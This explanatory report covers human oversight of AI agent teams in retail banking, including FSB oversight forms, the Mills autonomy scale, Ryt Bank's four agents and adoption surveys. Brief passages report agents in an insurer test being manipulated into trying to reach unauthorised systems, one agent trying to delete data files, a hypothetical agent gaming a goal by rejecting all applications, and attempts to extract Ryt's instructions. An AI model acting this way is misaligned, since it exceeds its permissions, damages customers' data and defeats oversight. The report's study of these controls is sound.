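# Human oversight of AI agent teams in retail banking operations

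## What is a team of AI agents in a bank, and what does overseeing one mean?

An AI agent is software built on a language model that plans steps towards a goal and acts through tools such as databases and payment systems. Retail banks, which hold people's current accounts, cards and loans, have started to give agents work that clerks, call handlers and analysts used to do. Often a bank uses several agents that do separate tasks and pass work to one another within one process. This is called an agent team, or multi-agent system. The staff around such a team spend less time on cases and more on instructing the agents, checking their output and answering for the results. This work is called human oversight, and it covers very different arrangements, from a clerk who approves every decision to a director who sees none of them.

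A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a bank connects it to tools and lets it choose which to use. A tool is ordinary software that the model calls by writing a request in a fixed format, for example to look up an address, fetch a balance or create a payment. The program around the model runs the request and returns the result, the model chooses the next step, and this repeats until the task ends or a rule stops it. Permissions determine which requests go through. An agent that can only read customer records can reach a wrong conclusion about a customer, and one that can also change them can introduce errors into the records.

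*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, uses "agent" only for systems that decide for themselves how to approach a task, which tools to use and when to ask a person. Many older workflows that follow fixed rules are now also called agents. The difference matters for checking the work because a tester can list every path through a scripted workflow, whereas an agent may take different paths through two similar cases.

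### One application, five agents

Maria Kowalczyk, an invented customer, applies for a current account on her phone. The bank handles her application with five agents under an orchestrator, the agent or program that splits a job, assigns the parts to other agents and combines the results.

The orchestrator opens a case file and sends the photos of Kowalczyk's passport and payslip to the document reader. This agent extracts her name, date of birth, passport number and address, and gives each a confidence score, an estimate of how likely the reading is to be right. Glare covers part of the surname, so that score is low. A clerk could then look at the photo and type the name, or the orchestrator could ask Kowalczyk for a better photo, which would take her a minute and cost the bank almost nothing.

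The identity checker then compares her selfie with the passport portrait and looks up her address with a credit reference agency. The agency has no record of her there, because she moved three weeks ago. A clerk might ring her, but the agent, if its instructions allow, asks her to upload the tenancy agreement.

Next the sanctions screener compares her name and date of birth with lists of people and firms that the law forbids the bank to deal with. The search tolerates differences in spelling, so it returns a hit for someone with a similar surname, born in the same year in another country. Most such hits are false. The agent compares the birthplaces and proposes to dismiss the hit. If a person reviews only one step in the process, this is a good one to choose, because a wrong dismissal may break the law and no later agent will look at the hit again. Escalation means passing a case from an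 agent to a person because a rule requires it, there is doubt about the case, or the customer asks.

The case writer writes a one-page summary of the file, with a risk rating and a recommendation to open the account. The quality checker compares the summary with the file and the bank's policy, finds that the list of evidence omits the tenancy agreement, and sends it back. Once the second version passes, the orchestrator calls the tool that creates the account. An onboarding officer could approve the file before that call or review a sample of new accounts the next morning, or no one might look at the case until Kowalczyk complains.

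A person's place in the process affects what they can know. The clerk who deciphers the surname sees the passport. Unless the bank shows more, the officer at the end sees only the case writer's page, which repeats the surname as the document reader read it. If that reading was wrong, the sanctions search ran on the wrong name, and the officer approves a clean result that doesn't apply to the customer. Mills therefore treats the point of approval as only part of the design, because firms also have to decide what reviewers see and how they record a challenge.

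### The operations that agents enter

Kowalczyk's application goes through onboarding, the process of taking on new customers. Most of that work is KYC ("know your customer"), which covers the identity and risk checks a bank makes on new and existing customers. Once she has an account, she will mostly deal with the contact centre, which handles lost cards, balance queries, changes of address and, occasionally, calls from people who are being defrauded at that moment. If she challenges a card payment, a disputes team collects the evidence, contacts the merchant's bank and either refunds her or refuses. If she wants a loan, lending staff verify her income and judge whether she can afford it. Collections staff deal with borrowers who have missed payments, many of whom have other problems too.

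Financial-crime staff work out of her sight on anti-money-laundering (AML) alerts, which are warnings that a transaction or customer looks suspicious and needs investigation. An investigator pulls the account history and either closes the alert with a written reason or prepares a report for the authorities.

Banks have adopted AI rapidly in operations and risk management but more cautiously in core customer-facing financial decisions, according to the consultation draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) from the Financial Stability Board (FSB). The FSB coordinates the work of national financial authorities, and its recommendations are not binding.

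Mills expects firms to sort tasks by risk, with more automation where work is routine and easy to reverse and stronger controls where an action is high in value or significantly affects what a customer receives. That is sensible, but reversibility can be hard to judge from the task alone. A change of address looks easy to undo, but it is a common first step in account theft because the bank then sends the replacement card to the new address.

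### Maker-checker and the three lines of defence

Banks that adopt AI agents already have controls to keep the bank from acting on one person's mistake or dishonesty. One is maker-checker, the rule that whoever prepares a transaction may not also approve it. For example, one clerk enters a £40,000 transfer, and a second clerk, under a separate login, compares it with the customer's instruction and releases it. The second clerk may catch a mistake, and a clerk who wants to steal needs an accomplice. Both benefits require the two clerks to judge independently as well as hold separate roles.

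The simplest way to apply maker-checker control to AI agents is to have the agent act as maker and a person as checker. The Financial Stability Board's draft comes close to this for payments. It suggests human approval or dual authorisation above a certain value, a person between the agent and the payment system, and a record of what the agent did. It also suggests giving each agent its own documented identifier. Without these identifiers, a log cannot show who made a transaction and who checked it.

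When one agent checks another's work, as the quality checker did with Kowalczyk's file, their two identifiers would satisfy the letter of maker-checker. But if both agents run on the same model, a forged payslip that gets past the maker may well get past the checker. The same engineer may also have written both sets of instructions. It seems safer to count the quality checker as part of the making and to reserve the word "check" for a person, or at least for a system with its own source of information.

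The three lines of defence divide risk control among business units, independent risk and compliance staff, and internal audit. Business units do the work and own its risks. Risk and compliance staff set limits and challenge the business. Auditors examine whether the other two did their jobs. In the example, the onboarding department owns the agent team, so the agent owner works there. The agent owner is the named employee who answers for an agent's purpose, permissions and results. Compliance staff write the rule on which sanctions hits an agent may dismiss, and test whether it holds. Auditors later examine a sample of files. The Financial Stability Board similarly proposes that the staff who monitor an AI system after launch should not be those who designed it, though a bank could arrange that within a single department.

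Agents can change quickly, which strains this structure. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the Financial Stability Board's final report, published on 15 October, on how agents' actions and capabilities can shift when they gain new tools or receive new prompts. A one-line edit to an agent's instructions can amount to rewriting a whole department's procedure overnight, a change that an annual compliance review will miss.

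The Board has also changed its mind about how far to compare agents with staff. In June it suggested adapting human resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the final version replaces that suggestion with a warning that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. This looks like an improvement. A clerk asked to reduce the number of incomplete applications knows not to reject them all, but an agent might do so because it is the quickest way to meet the goal, and a control designed for clerks would be unlikely to catch it.

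### Six forms of oversight

In the June draft the Financial Stability Board lists six common forms of human oversight, and leaves the list open.

Under human-in-the-loop oversight, a person approves each decision before it takes effect. An onboarding officer would review every applicant's file, including Kowalczyk's, and no account would be opened until the officer agreed. The Board thinks this may suit work where accuracy matters more than speed, and gives the approval of a health insurance claim as an example. The drawback is that review hours grow in proportion to the number of cases.

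Under human-on-the-loop oversight, the system acts on its own while a person monitors it and steps in when needed. In the Board's example, which could apply to any contact centre, a chatbot answers routine questions, and staff get an alert when software that estimates customers' mood from their wording detects frustration, or when there are more requests than the chatbot can handle. The account team could work the same way, passing files without review unless a confidence score falls below a set level. The person would then see only the files that trigger an alert, and a misread surname with a high confidence score would not trigger one.

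Human-in-command is an arrangement in which people set the agents' limits and autonomy but do not approve individual decisions. For example, the head of onboarding might let the team open basic accounts for UK residents but forbid it to open business accounts or grant overdrafts. The Financial Stability Board intends this form of oversight for highly autonomous systems such as agents, probably in part because they can make more decisions than people can review. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes the oversight recommendations in the Board's draft as shaped by the limits of what human review can achieve at scale.

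In AI-in-the-loop oversight, AI helps people oversee other AI. In financial crime, for instance, a monitoring program could track the share of AML alerts an agent closes each day and warn an investigator when it jumps. The Board expects the need for this to grow as institutions run more AI systems. It accepts that machines may do most of the active monitoring in some cases, while institutions and individuals remain ultimately accountable.

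A kill switch lets a person halt or constrain the system, and the draft's version includes a gradual handover from autonomous to human operation. For example, if a collections agent started offering repayment plans that the bank could not honour, the bank could stop it from making offers, let it keep answering balance questions, and send other requests to staff, provided it still had staff who knew how to negotiate a plan. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case study from the final report that shows why a bank might want such a switch. During testing at a large life insurer, people could manipulate agents into trying to access systems they were not authorised to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. This evidence comes from a test in insurance rather than from live banking operations, and tight permissions ought to stop such attempts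 before anyone needs to use a kill switch.

Contestability lets people appeal against an AI output and obtain redress. The draft's example is a borrower who suspects their loan was refused because of bias. Kowalczyk could appeal if the team turned her down over the address. This safeguard works only after a decision has been made, and it can correct wrongful refusals but not wrongful approvals, because an impostor who opened an account with a stolen passport will not appeal.

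A bank can combine several of the six forms. In the same application, it could put a person in the loop for sanctions hits and on the loop for everything else, and also offer a kill switch and an appeal. The draft also envisages triggers that move a process from one form to another when performance falls or a user asks.

The final report keeps human oversight among its 12 voluntary practices, as DIGIT lists them, and still ties the intensity of that oversight to materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability, according to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026). The Board added that higher-risk uses need more intensive oversight and that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, CNA reports. A bank that relies on human-in-command alone, with limits set at the top but no points at which agents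 must stop for approval, would therefore now fall some way short of the guidance.

### The human part, from operator to observer

The FSB lists forms to choose from, while Mills offers a five-level scale adapted from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper by Feng and colleagues. Each level is named after the human's role. The review's examples concern consumers, such as a switching plan for a savings account, but the scale works just as well for a bank's own staff. The last column of the table below applies it to Kowalczyk's application.

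| Level | Human role | What the AI does | In the account application |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on demand | The officer asks it to extract the passport details and does the rest |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and acts together with the human | The officer and the AI share out the checks and revise the file together |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads, while the human gives guidance | The AI runs the checks and asks the officer how to treat the missing address |
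| 4 | Approver | Acts, while the human signs off key steps | The agents complete the file and the officer authorises the account |
| 5 | Observer | Acts within agreed limits, while the human monitors | The agents open the account and the officer reads logs and totals |

The consultant level (level 3) is easy to misread, and the review itself describes it inconsistently. In the executive summary, the AI compares options and makes a recommendation, and the human decides. In the diagram of the scale, the AI leads and the human gives guidance. These are different roles, so a bank that describes a process as level 3 should specify which it means.

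An officer at level 1 handles every file and knows each one. By level 4, the officer makes one decision per file, on evidence that agents have selected. By level 5, the officer may know only that the team opened 412 accounts overnight and escalated nine. As the levels rise, control depends more and more on the limits and permissions that people set in advance. Mills finds the deepest problems at the observer level, where it becomes difficult to establish consent, audit what happened and put it right. A legal briefing on Mondaq summarises the review as finding that the UK's rules on the personal responsibility of senior managers work well up to the consultant level and come under pressure from the approver level upwards.

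Having a person as approver is a looser arrangement than human-in-the-loop. The Financial Stability Board defines human-in-the-loop as human approval of all decisions made by AI, while the approver on the Mills scale authorises key steps. Before the officer saw Kowalczyk's file, the agents had decided how to read her surname, accepted a tenancy agreement as proof of address, dismissed a sanctions hit and rated her low-risk. A bank with this process could truthfully say that a person approves every new account, even though people would be approving perhaps one decision in five.

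Mills doubts that much of finance will become entirely autonomous, but two trends push in that direction. Firms increasingly combine agents into teams, which can take on longer jobs than a single agent, and single agents can also complete longer tasks than before. The review cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for the length of software task that the best models finish about half the time. In March 2024 this was a task that would take a person roughly four minutes, and in February 2026 it was one that would take 12 hours. The review also mentions early signs that the figure could reach a week. These figures show the trend better than they show what a bank can safely delegate today, because they cover only software tasks and a 50% success rate would be useless for sanctions screening.

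### When oversight is meaningful

A label such as "human-in-the-loop" describes a position in a process, and someone can hold that position without doing anything useful. The Financial Stability Board's draft therefore defines oversight as meaningful when the people involved have sufficient ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It contrasts this with oversight that is nominal or exists to satisfy a compliance checklist.

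Ability depends on training, information and time. The officer at the end of the account process needs to know what the agents tend to get wrong, see the passport image next to the extracted name, and have enough time to compare them. Mills points to the same weak spots: reviewers who are overloaded, lack the right information or rely too readily on the model's output.

Authority means that the officer can refuse the account, send the file back or stop the team, and that the decision stands. An officer who must first persuade a manager with a target for new accounts has less authority than the job description suggests.

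Banks will probably find incentives the easiest part of oversight to neglect. If approving a file takes one click and rejecting it takes a written explanation, and the bank ranks officers by files per hour, it gives them an incentive to agree with the agents. The Financial Stability Board proposes performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions as a defence against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

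The Board also wants institutions to assess whether their overseers are effective, partly by looking at patterns of approval. A reviewer who never changes anything may be rubber-stamping, which means approving an agent's proposals so routinely that the approval no longer works as a check. Constant overrides suggest something is wrong with the agents. Constant approval is harder to interpret. Suppose five files in every thousand are bad. A perfect reviewer approves 995 of them and a reviewer who approves everything without looking approves all 1,000, so their approval rates differ by only half a percentage point. To tell them apart, the bank has to know which files were bad, for instance because it planted them.

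## Which banking work do agents already do?

Most of the agents that banks run today look things up, write drafts, sort messages or check code. Few are allowed to move money or settle a customer's case. One exception is at a young Malaysian bank, where customers can pay someone by typing a sentence. The system's builders have explained how its agents work together in far more detail than large banks have given about theirs.

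### Payments by conversation at Ryt Bank

Ryt Bank is a licensed digital bank whose customers deal with it mainly through a chat window. *Banking Done Right* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes Ryt AI, the system behind that window. The team comes from Universiti Malaya, YTL AI Labs and the bank, so all the results are reported by the people who built the system.

A transfer in an ordinary banking app reportedly takes five to eight screens and 30 to 45 seconds. A Ryt customer instead types a request such as "tsfr 200 to bank acc", or uploads a photo of a bill or a screenshot of a chat. Four agents, called Guardrails, Intent, Payment and FAQ, share the work of responding.

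The Guardrails agent reads the message first and either passes it on or assigns it to a category of violation, such as fraud, a request for someone else's private data, or an attempt to make the system reveal its instructions. When someone reports a new way around this agent, engineers block it within hours by editing the agent's instructions, and later train the defence into the model.

The Intent agent then decides whether the customer wants to make a payment, see past transactions, ask a general question or just chat. The builders trained it on about 100,000 anonymised examples full of the typos and mixed languages of Malaysian banking messages, so it recognises "tsfr" as a payment. If the request is unclear, it asks the customer what they meant.

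The Payment agent turns the request into a form with five fields: the recipient's name, the recipient's bank, an account number or other identifier, the amount, and a reference. The message above contains only the amount, so the agent must ask for the missing details. Ordinary software checks the form against banking rules, for example that the bank exists and the amount is above zero. The bank's payment system checks the balance and the transaction limits and screens the transfer for money laundering. Before any money moves, the customer sees a summary and chooses to approve, decline or edit it.

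General questions go instead to the FAQ agent. It rewrites the question so that it makes sense by itself, searches the bank's help texts for the closest passages and writes an answer from the best ones. For example, if a customer who has just asked about favourite payees writes "How many can I save?", the agent searches for how many favourite payees a customer can save.

The four agents communicate only by passing along a shared record in JSON, a text format built from labelled fields. They always work in the same order: guardrails, intent, action, confirmation. All four run on the same in-house language model, a version of ILMU with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Each loads its own instructions and a small add-on that the builders trained for its task. The fixed order helps anyone investigating a mistake, since the record should show which agent filled in the wrong field.

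The investigator would have to act quickly, though, because Ryt AI discards the customer's messages, the extracted fields and the decisions when a session ends. That limits what a hacker could steal, but it is hard to reconcile with the verifiable audit trail that Chua and colleagues also promise. If a customer complained a week later, the bank would presumably still have a record of the payment but not the messages that led to it.

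Chua and colleagues call the confirmation step human-in-the-loop, and the human is the customer. Malaysian rules require an explicit action by the customer for every transfer. They also require a second proof of identity, such as a password or fingerprint, when a transfer to another person, or the day's total, exceeds 250 ringgit. For payments to shops, the limit applies only to each single payment. A customer is well placed to notice that the form says 2,000 ringgit instead of 200, but not that the account belongs to a fraudster, and the design has no step at which an employee checks a transfer. Ryt's staff set the guardrail policies, revise the instructions and test the system, so their role is closest to human-in-command on the Financial Stability Board's list.

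At the time of the paper, Ryt AI had more than 50,000 users and handled about 80,000 transactions a month. Fewer than 1.5% of cases in the bank's logs contained a hallucination (made-up output), and most of these came from the FAQ agent. The bank tolerates hallucinations in up to 2% of FAQ answers and 0.5% of payments. If all 80,000 transactions were payments, the 0.5% ceiling would allow 400 faulty ones a month to reach the validator or the customer. Chua and colleagues say that such cases are rare and that the safeguards keep them from affecting what the bank executes. They do not report how many customers approved a payment that the agents had got wrong, which would be the best test of this claim.

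Another test compared ILMU with two OpenAI and two Google models on accuracy, speed, cost, risk and language, using 2,000 conversations that a language model drafted and specialists corrected. The results are scores scaled from 0 to 1, so they rank the models but don't show how often each one failed.

### What the large banks have handed over

British banks were mostly still running pilots at the end of 2025. Jessica Rusu of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) expected customer-facing agents to reach the market "in earnest" early in 2026, according to Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). By February, Lloyds Banking Group, which has 27 million customers, was launching what it calls the UK's first agentic financial assistant. In *AI Agents + Humans*, written for the trade site CX Today, Wilkinson (2026) reports that the assistant helps with routine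 jobs such as managing cards and blocking subscriptions, and that Lloyds keeps people in the loop for complex decisions. Both jobs are fairly easy to undo. Wilkinson gives no rule for separating routine work from complex decisions.

Lloyds estimates that generative AI, which produces text or other content, was worth about £50 million to the bank in 2025, and it expects agents to add £100 million in 2026. The 2025 figure covers all of the bank's generative AI, not just agents, in a year when more than 50 AI uses went live. The bank also says that checking a mortgage applicant's income now takes seconds instead of days, and that complex fraud and dispute cases take days instead of weeks. These figures measure only speed, so the new income check would look like an improvement even if it accepted more forged payslips than the old one.

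At Citi, agents work on software, not customers' accounts. American Banker's *How Citi, Citizens, TD deploy AI agents without upsetting humans* reports that the bank has given coding agents to its 40,000 developers, and that the agents have done more than a million code reviews, or about 25 per developer. They also upgrade middleware, the software that connects other programs, and write documentation for old code. A developer reviews the finished work as they would a colleague's. Citi was probably comfortable using agents at this scale because it chose tasks that are deterministic and easy to test. A test can show within minutes that an agent has broken a program, but no comparable test exists for an agent that wrongly dismisses a sanctions hit.

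Citizens, a Rhode Island bank, has gone further in customer operations. Its agents classify incoming complaints and reply to the customers, though American Banker does not report whether an employee reads the replies first. Staff typically review about 5% of call transcripts for accuracy and tone, and when the article appeared, Citizens was piloting agents that check every call. In this pilot, AI oversees mainly human work, the reverse of the usual arrangement. The agents might catch far more bad calls than a 5% sample would, but only if they recognise a bad call about as well as the reviewers do.

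TD's tool is among the more cautious. It finds answers in the bank's internal guidance and gives them to contact centre staff, who then talk to the customer. TD says that 80% of these staff began using it in the first month and that it is extending the tool to branches. The figure shows that staff were willing to try the tool, but not that their answers improved.

JPMorgan, like Goldman Sachs, does not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times article. That rule applies to financial markets, so it is weak evidence of what JPMorgan's agents may do in retail banking.

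In February 2026, Bank of Valletta in Malta announced plans to use Oracle's agents for loan applications, credit decisions and customer contact by the middle of the year. Oracle, which sells the agents, says they have built-in points where a person must give approval. If the bank carried out the whole plan, its agents would be more closely involved in decisions about individual customers than those at Lloyds or Citi.

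### How many firms use agents

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) reports its fourth survey of financial firms with the FCA. Of 196 firms, 86% use AI, up from 75% in 2024. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that 80% already deploy agents and another 14% plan to within a year. Most of these agents make recommendations, which a person then decides whether to carry out. Firms use them for internal productivity, coding help and messages to customers. Fewer than 10% use or plan to use agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments.

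Only 2% of firms in the survey for Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reported agents with broad autonomy. Legal 500 notes that the figures on agents come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey. The 2% is therefore about two firms, and one more or one fewer would change it by half. Legal 500 also notes that the results describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector.

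The 2024 survey also produced a figure of 2%, but it counted uses of AI while the later survey counted firms, so the two figures cannot show a trend in either direction. According to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*, 55% of the uses that 118 firms reported in 2024 involved some automated decision-making, and 2% were fully autonomous. A bank with one autonomous use out of 50 would have added one use to the 2024 survey's autonomous count, but would count as a whole firm in the later survey.

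The widest international survey is the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which drew on 628 organisations in 151 jurisdictions. It found that 52% of the 352 financial technology firms (fintechs) and traditional institutions surveyed are adopting agentic AI. The other 276 organisations were AI vendors and regulators.

Two surveys from the same year cover Hong Kong. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* reports a survey of large groups by the Securities and Futures Commission, which regulates investment firms. HK01's *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90%* reports the Academy of Finance's survey of financial institutions more generally. The last row of the table below comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, as reported by CIO Dive.

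| Survey | Date | Who answered | Result on agents | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England and FCA | Published October 2026 | 105 UK firms | 80% deploy them, 2% with broad autonomy | Legal 500 |
| Cambridge | Published April 2026 | 203 fintechs and 149 traditional institutions | 23% at an advanced stage, 29% piloting | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| Securities and Futures Commission | July to August 2026 | 20 large groups and their 78 licensed Hong Kong firms | 30% use them, 25% piloting | HK01 |
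| Academy of Finance | January to July 2026 | Hong Kong financial institutions | 13% use them, 56% plan to | HK01 |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Published June 2026 | Financial services firms | 62% deploy them, 93% of those with autonomy | CIO Dive |

The figures differ partly because the surveys' respondents differed in type and size. In the Cambridge sample, 57% of fintechs but only 45% of traditional institutions were adopting agents. The ten largest users in the UK survey account for 43% of the AI systems reported, and the Hong Kong commission's large groups were more than twice as likely to use agents as the Academy's institutions.

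What counts as use matters at least as much. Cambridge's 52% falls to 23% if pilots are excluded, and the Academy's 13% rises to 69% if plans are included. In December 2025 the research and advisory firm Gartner forecast that 40% of financial firms would be using agents by the end of 2026, Reuters reported. That forecast is below Cambridge's 52% but three times the Academy's 13%.

The meaning of "autonomy" varies even more. The Cloud Security Alliance's figures imply that about 58% of all financial firms have given agents some autonomy, while in the UK survey 2% have agents with broad autonomy. Both could be true, since an agent that looks up a balance without asking for approval has some autonomy, but hardly anyone would call that broad.

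Surveys by companies that sell software or advice tend to give higher figures. Finastra, which sells banking software, found that only 1% of UK financial firms use no AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence now finance sector’s ‘connective tissue’*, compared with 14% in the Bank of England's survey. Finastra questioned senior executives at large firms, which may explain the gap. The consultancy EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) covers 1,754 business and government leaders. Among their organisations, 41% let agents make or approve material decisions and 21% let them initiate financial transactions. These figures come from many industries, so they don't contradict the caution of UK financial firms. EY also sells help with the controls that its survey found missing.

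The number of agents a bank has is hard to interpret. Technology Record's *Agentic AI marks new operational phase for financial services* reports that the Bank of England has 2,000 agents among its 5,800 staff and expects to have 5,000. But it is a central bank with no retail customers, and many of its agents are presumably small tools for one person or team, while a retail bank could rely on just two agents for every payment.

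People in the industry also disagree about whether pilots still dominate. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) describes the task as moving beyond isolated pilots, while *Agents of Change* (2026), from the trade body techUK, insists that the deployments it documents are in production. Both could be right, since techUK selected its examples and most projects elsewhere may still be trials. Cambridge's figures fit that reading, with more firms piloting agents than scaling them.

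The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that projects stay in trials partly because risk staff in the second line of defence are cautious, according to participants at its meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025. Participants disagreed about whether this level of caution was right. Several said that their usual way of validating a model, which relies on understanding how it turns inputs into outputs, would no longer work as agents become widespread.

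### What counts as an agent, and what it is worth

Alexander and Xiao (2026) argue in *An agentic bank*, a Risk.net article, that banks' claims of adoption should be treated with some skepticism, because "agentic" has no clear definition and nobody has a good way to measure the return on investment.

They have a strong case on the definition. The Financial Stability Board reserves the term for autonomous systems that can plan, reason and carry out complex goals independently, and Mills is about as strict. Observer's *Banking’s Next Interface Isn’t an App. It’s an A.I. Agent* (2026), an opinion piece from the bank Sygnum, defines an agent more loosely, as a language model that calls tools in a loop until the task is done. It also separates agents that help individual employees from agents inside a process, such as those that check identity documents or monitor transactions. Adoption surveys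 usually combine both kinds in one percentage.

Ryt's Payment agent arguably fails the stricter tests, because it fills in a form, asks for what is missing and hands over to a fixed sequence of checks, without choosing its own steps. Citi's coding agents probably pass, since an agent that upgrades a program has to work out which files to open and what to change. So the system that moves customers' money is less agentic than the one whose work a developer can test, which looks like sensible design. Knowing whether a bank uses agents is therefore little help in working out what could go wrong. For oversight, it is more useful to know which tools a system can use without a person and whether anyone sees the result before it takes effect.

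At least in Hong Kong, the use of agents for the bank operations that seem best suited to agent teams is still largely at the planning stage. Institutions there prioritize internal work with many steps, such as KYC and AML checks. But over 70% of those in the Academy of Finance's survey described agents for customer onboarding, due diligence, transaction monitoring and fraud detection as something they would like to explore in the next three to five years. A process like Maria Kowalczyk's account application, with five agents and an automatic decision at the end, would be well ahead of what most of these institutions are doing.

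Some evidence also supports the complaint about returns. In the Cambridge survey, 55% of financial firms found the value of AI hard to measure, and the share among large institutions was 76%. About 40% reported higher profits from AI, and 43% reported no change. These answers cover all kinds of AI, so the figures for agents alone could be better or worse. Large banks may struggle more because they change many things at once. If disputes close faster after a bank has brought in agents, rewritten its procedures and replaced an old computer system, the bank can't easily tell which change caused the improvement.

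Ryt's 80,000 monthly transactions and Citi's million code reviews are counts of completed work, even if the definition of an agent is vague. Neither count includes the money or staff time the work required. Lloyds says that Athena, its search assistant for about 40,000 staff, cuts the time they spend looking for policies and information by roughly 66%. To calculate the return, the bank would have to subtract the time employees spend checking what the assistant found.

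## What do staff do when agents do the work?

Staff who work with agents write their instructions, check their findings, correct their output, take over cases they cannot finish, test them and decide what they may do. Most of these tasks existed before. Good team leaders have always written procedures and sampled finished files, but they had to fit this around the casework. Once agents do the casework, these tasks can fill the whole day.

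### Six kinds of work

Staff usually start writing an agent's instructions by breaking the old process into steps. Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America executive, analysed 5,000 banking processes to see which parts agents could take over. Most needed a complete redesign, according to American Banker's *Digital workers are coming. Managing them is a new challenge*. BNY, a New York bank that mainly serves large institutions rather than households, started with a narrow task. Its staff used to repair thousands of payments a day that had missing country codes or garbled addresses. An agent now reads the address, uses a mapping service to check whether "York" is the one in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia, checks the country code and sends the corrected payment to a person. This account comes from *The making of a frontier firm*, published by Microsoft,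 which sells AI to BNY.

Consultants disagree, sometimes within one firm, about how detailed instructions to agents should be. In McKinsey's *Banking and AI*, a partner at the firm describes the new skill as stating outcomes and boundaries instead of processes. But McKinsey (2025) reports that a large bank codified more than 50 policy questions and 300 subtasks when it built a tool to extract KYC data. Detailed instructions look more realistic for regulated work, because an agent told only to "produce a compliant file" has to guess what the bank's policy requires.

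When staff correct an agent's output, someone also has to change the system so that the agent doesn't repeat the mistake. Suppose an agent keeps rejecting tenancy agreements with electronic signatures. A reviewer accepts one and records why. A colleague then decides whether this was a one-off, edits the agent's instructions if it wasn't, and reruns a batch of old files to check that the edit hasn't broken anything else. Another McKinsey report, summarised by the news site Infobae in October 2026, recommends storing staff corrections in a shared knowledge base where agents can look up precedents and the bank's own vocabulary.

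Corrections can also be wrong. Reviewers at BNY sent back some error-free work by the payments agent because they were used to the old way of doing the job. Microsoft reports that the team responded with coaching, recalibration and retraining, but does not specify whether this changed the agent or the reviewers. A team can lower its rejection rate either by improving the agent or by teaching reviewers to object less.

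Reviewing means deciding whether to approve a proposed action before it takes effect. When a fund manager in Hong Kong emails BNY at 2 a.m. New York time to ask why a transfer hasn't settled, an agent assesses the urgency, gathers records from several systems and drafts a reply. A human manager then reviews the draft before it goes out. Reading it takes less time than finding the records did, but the manager still has to know what the records should contain.

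Handling exceptions means taking the cases that an agent cannot finish or that the bank's rules reserve for a person. Agents keep the easy cases, so staff get a harder mix. An analyst who used to check five simple cafés and one with owners in three countries may now see only cases like the last one. Fantini, Rigoni and colleagues at the consultancy BCG expect know-your-customer (KYC) departments to shrink into small teams of specialists who handle exceptions (*The Know-Your-Customer Agentic AI Revolution*, 2025).

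Staff start testing an agent before launch by running it on old cases whose right answers they know. After launch, they monitor it. BNY's supervisors have a live dashboard of volumes, processing times, missed transactions and approval outcomes. Most of these measures would look healthy even if the agent were quickly producing wrong answers. Clark (2026), in *Should bosses be paid less for managing AI bots?*, notes that agents tend to fail silently where other software crashes or displays an error. Someone therefore has to check finished cases. Andy Winskill, another consultant whom American Banker interviewed, recommends near-daily monitoring with regular samples of output to catch drift, a gradual loss of accuracy.

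Owning an agent means deciding what it is for and what it may access. The McKinsey report summarised by Infobae recommends that the owner also answer for risks and incidents, from launch to retirement. In practice, much of the job is access control. BNY assigns each copy of an agent to a narrow team to limit the information it can see, according to Finextra's *BNY to give AI-powered 'digital employees' their own emails*. Chabria suggests that the people who built an agent should manage it together with the head of the team that uses it, because the builders know how to repair it. That makes sense for repairs, but an agent with two managers needs a rule about which of them can switch it off.

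### A KYC team before and after

A hypothetical team of 24 at a retail bank rechecks the files of small businesses. It has 20 analysts, three quality checkers and a team leader. Each analyst completes four files a day, so the team completes 80.

For each file, an analyst downloads the company's accounts and its entry in the government register, lists the directors and shareholders, and works out who ultimately owns the business. The analyst compares the names with sanctions lists and with lists of politically exposed persons, people in prominent public posts who carry a higher risk of bribery. The analyst then searches for bad news about the company, looks at its transactions, and writes a memo with a risk rating. A quality checker rereads some of the finished files.

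The bank then copies a design McKinsey describes at an unnamed global bank. Ten squads of four or five agents each take one step and pass the result on. Each squad has a lead agent, two or three agents that do the work and a quality assurance agent that checks it. One squad extracts data from documents, another looks up the register, and others trace ownership, screen names and search the news. The last squad compiles a file with a summary, a recommendation and a detailed analysis, which a human supervisor reviews.

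| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting documents and register entries | Analysts | Agents |
| Tracing owners | Analysts | Agents, with unclear cases going to an analyst |
| Screening names | Analysts clear every hit | Agents propose dismissals, and an analyst decides on likely matches |
| Writing the memo | Analysts | Agents, with analysts writing up exceptions |
| Deciding on the file | Analysts | A reviewer reads the agents' file and decides |
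| Checking quality | Quality checkers reread a sample | Agents check every file, and a person rereads a sample |
| Turning policy into instructions | Analysts interpret the manual as they go | An instruction writer drafts, tests and updates the agents' instructions |
| Watching for drift | Nobody, as a separate task | A tester compares outputs with known answers |
| Setting permissions | IT staff, for each analyst | The team leader, now the agent owner, with IT staff |

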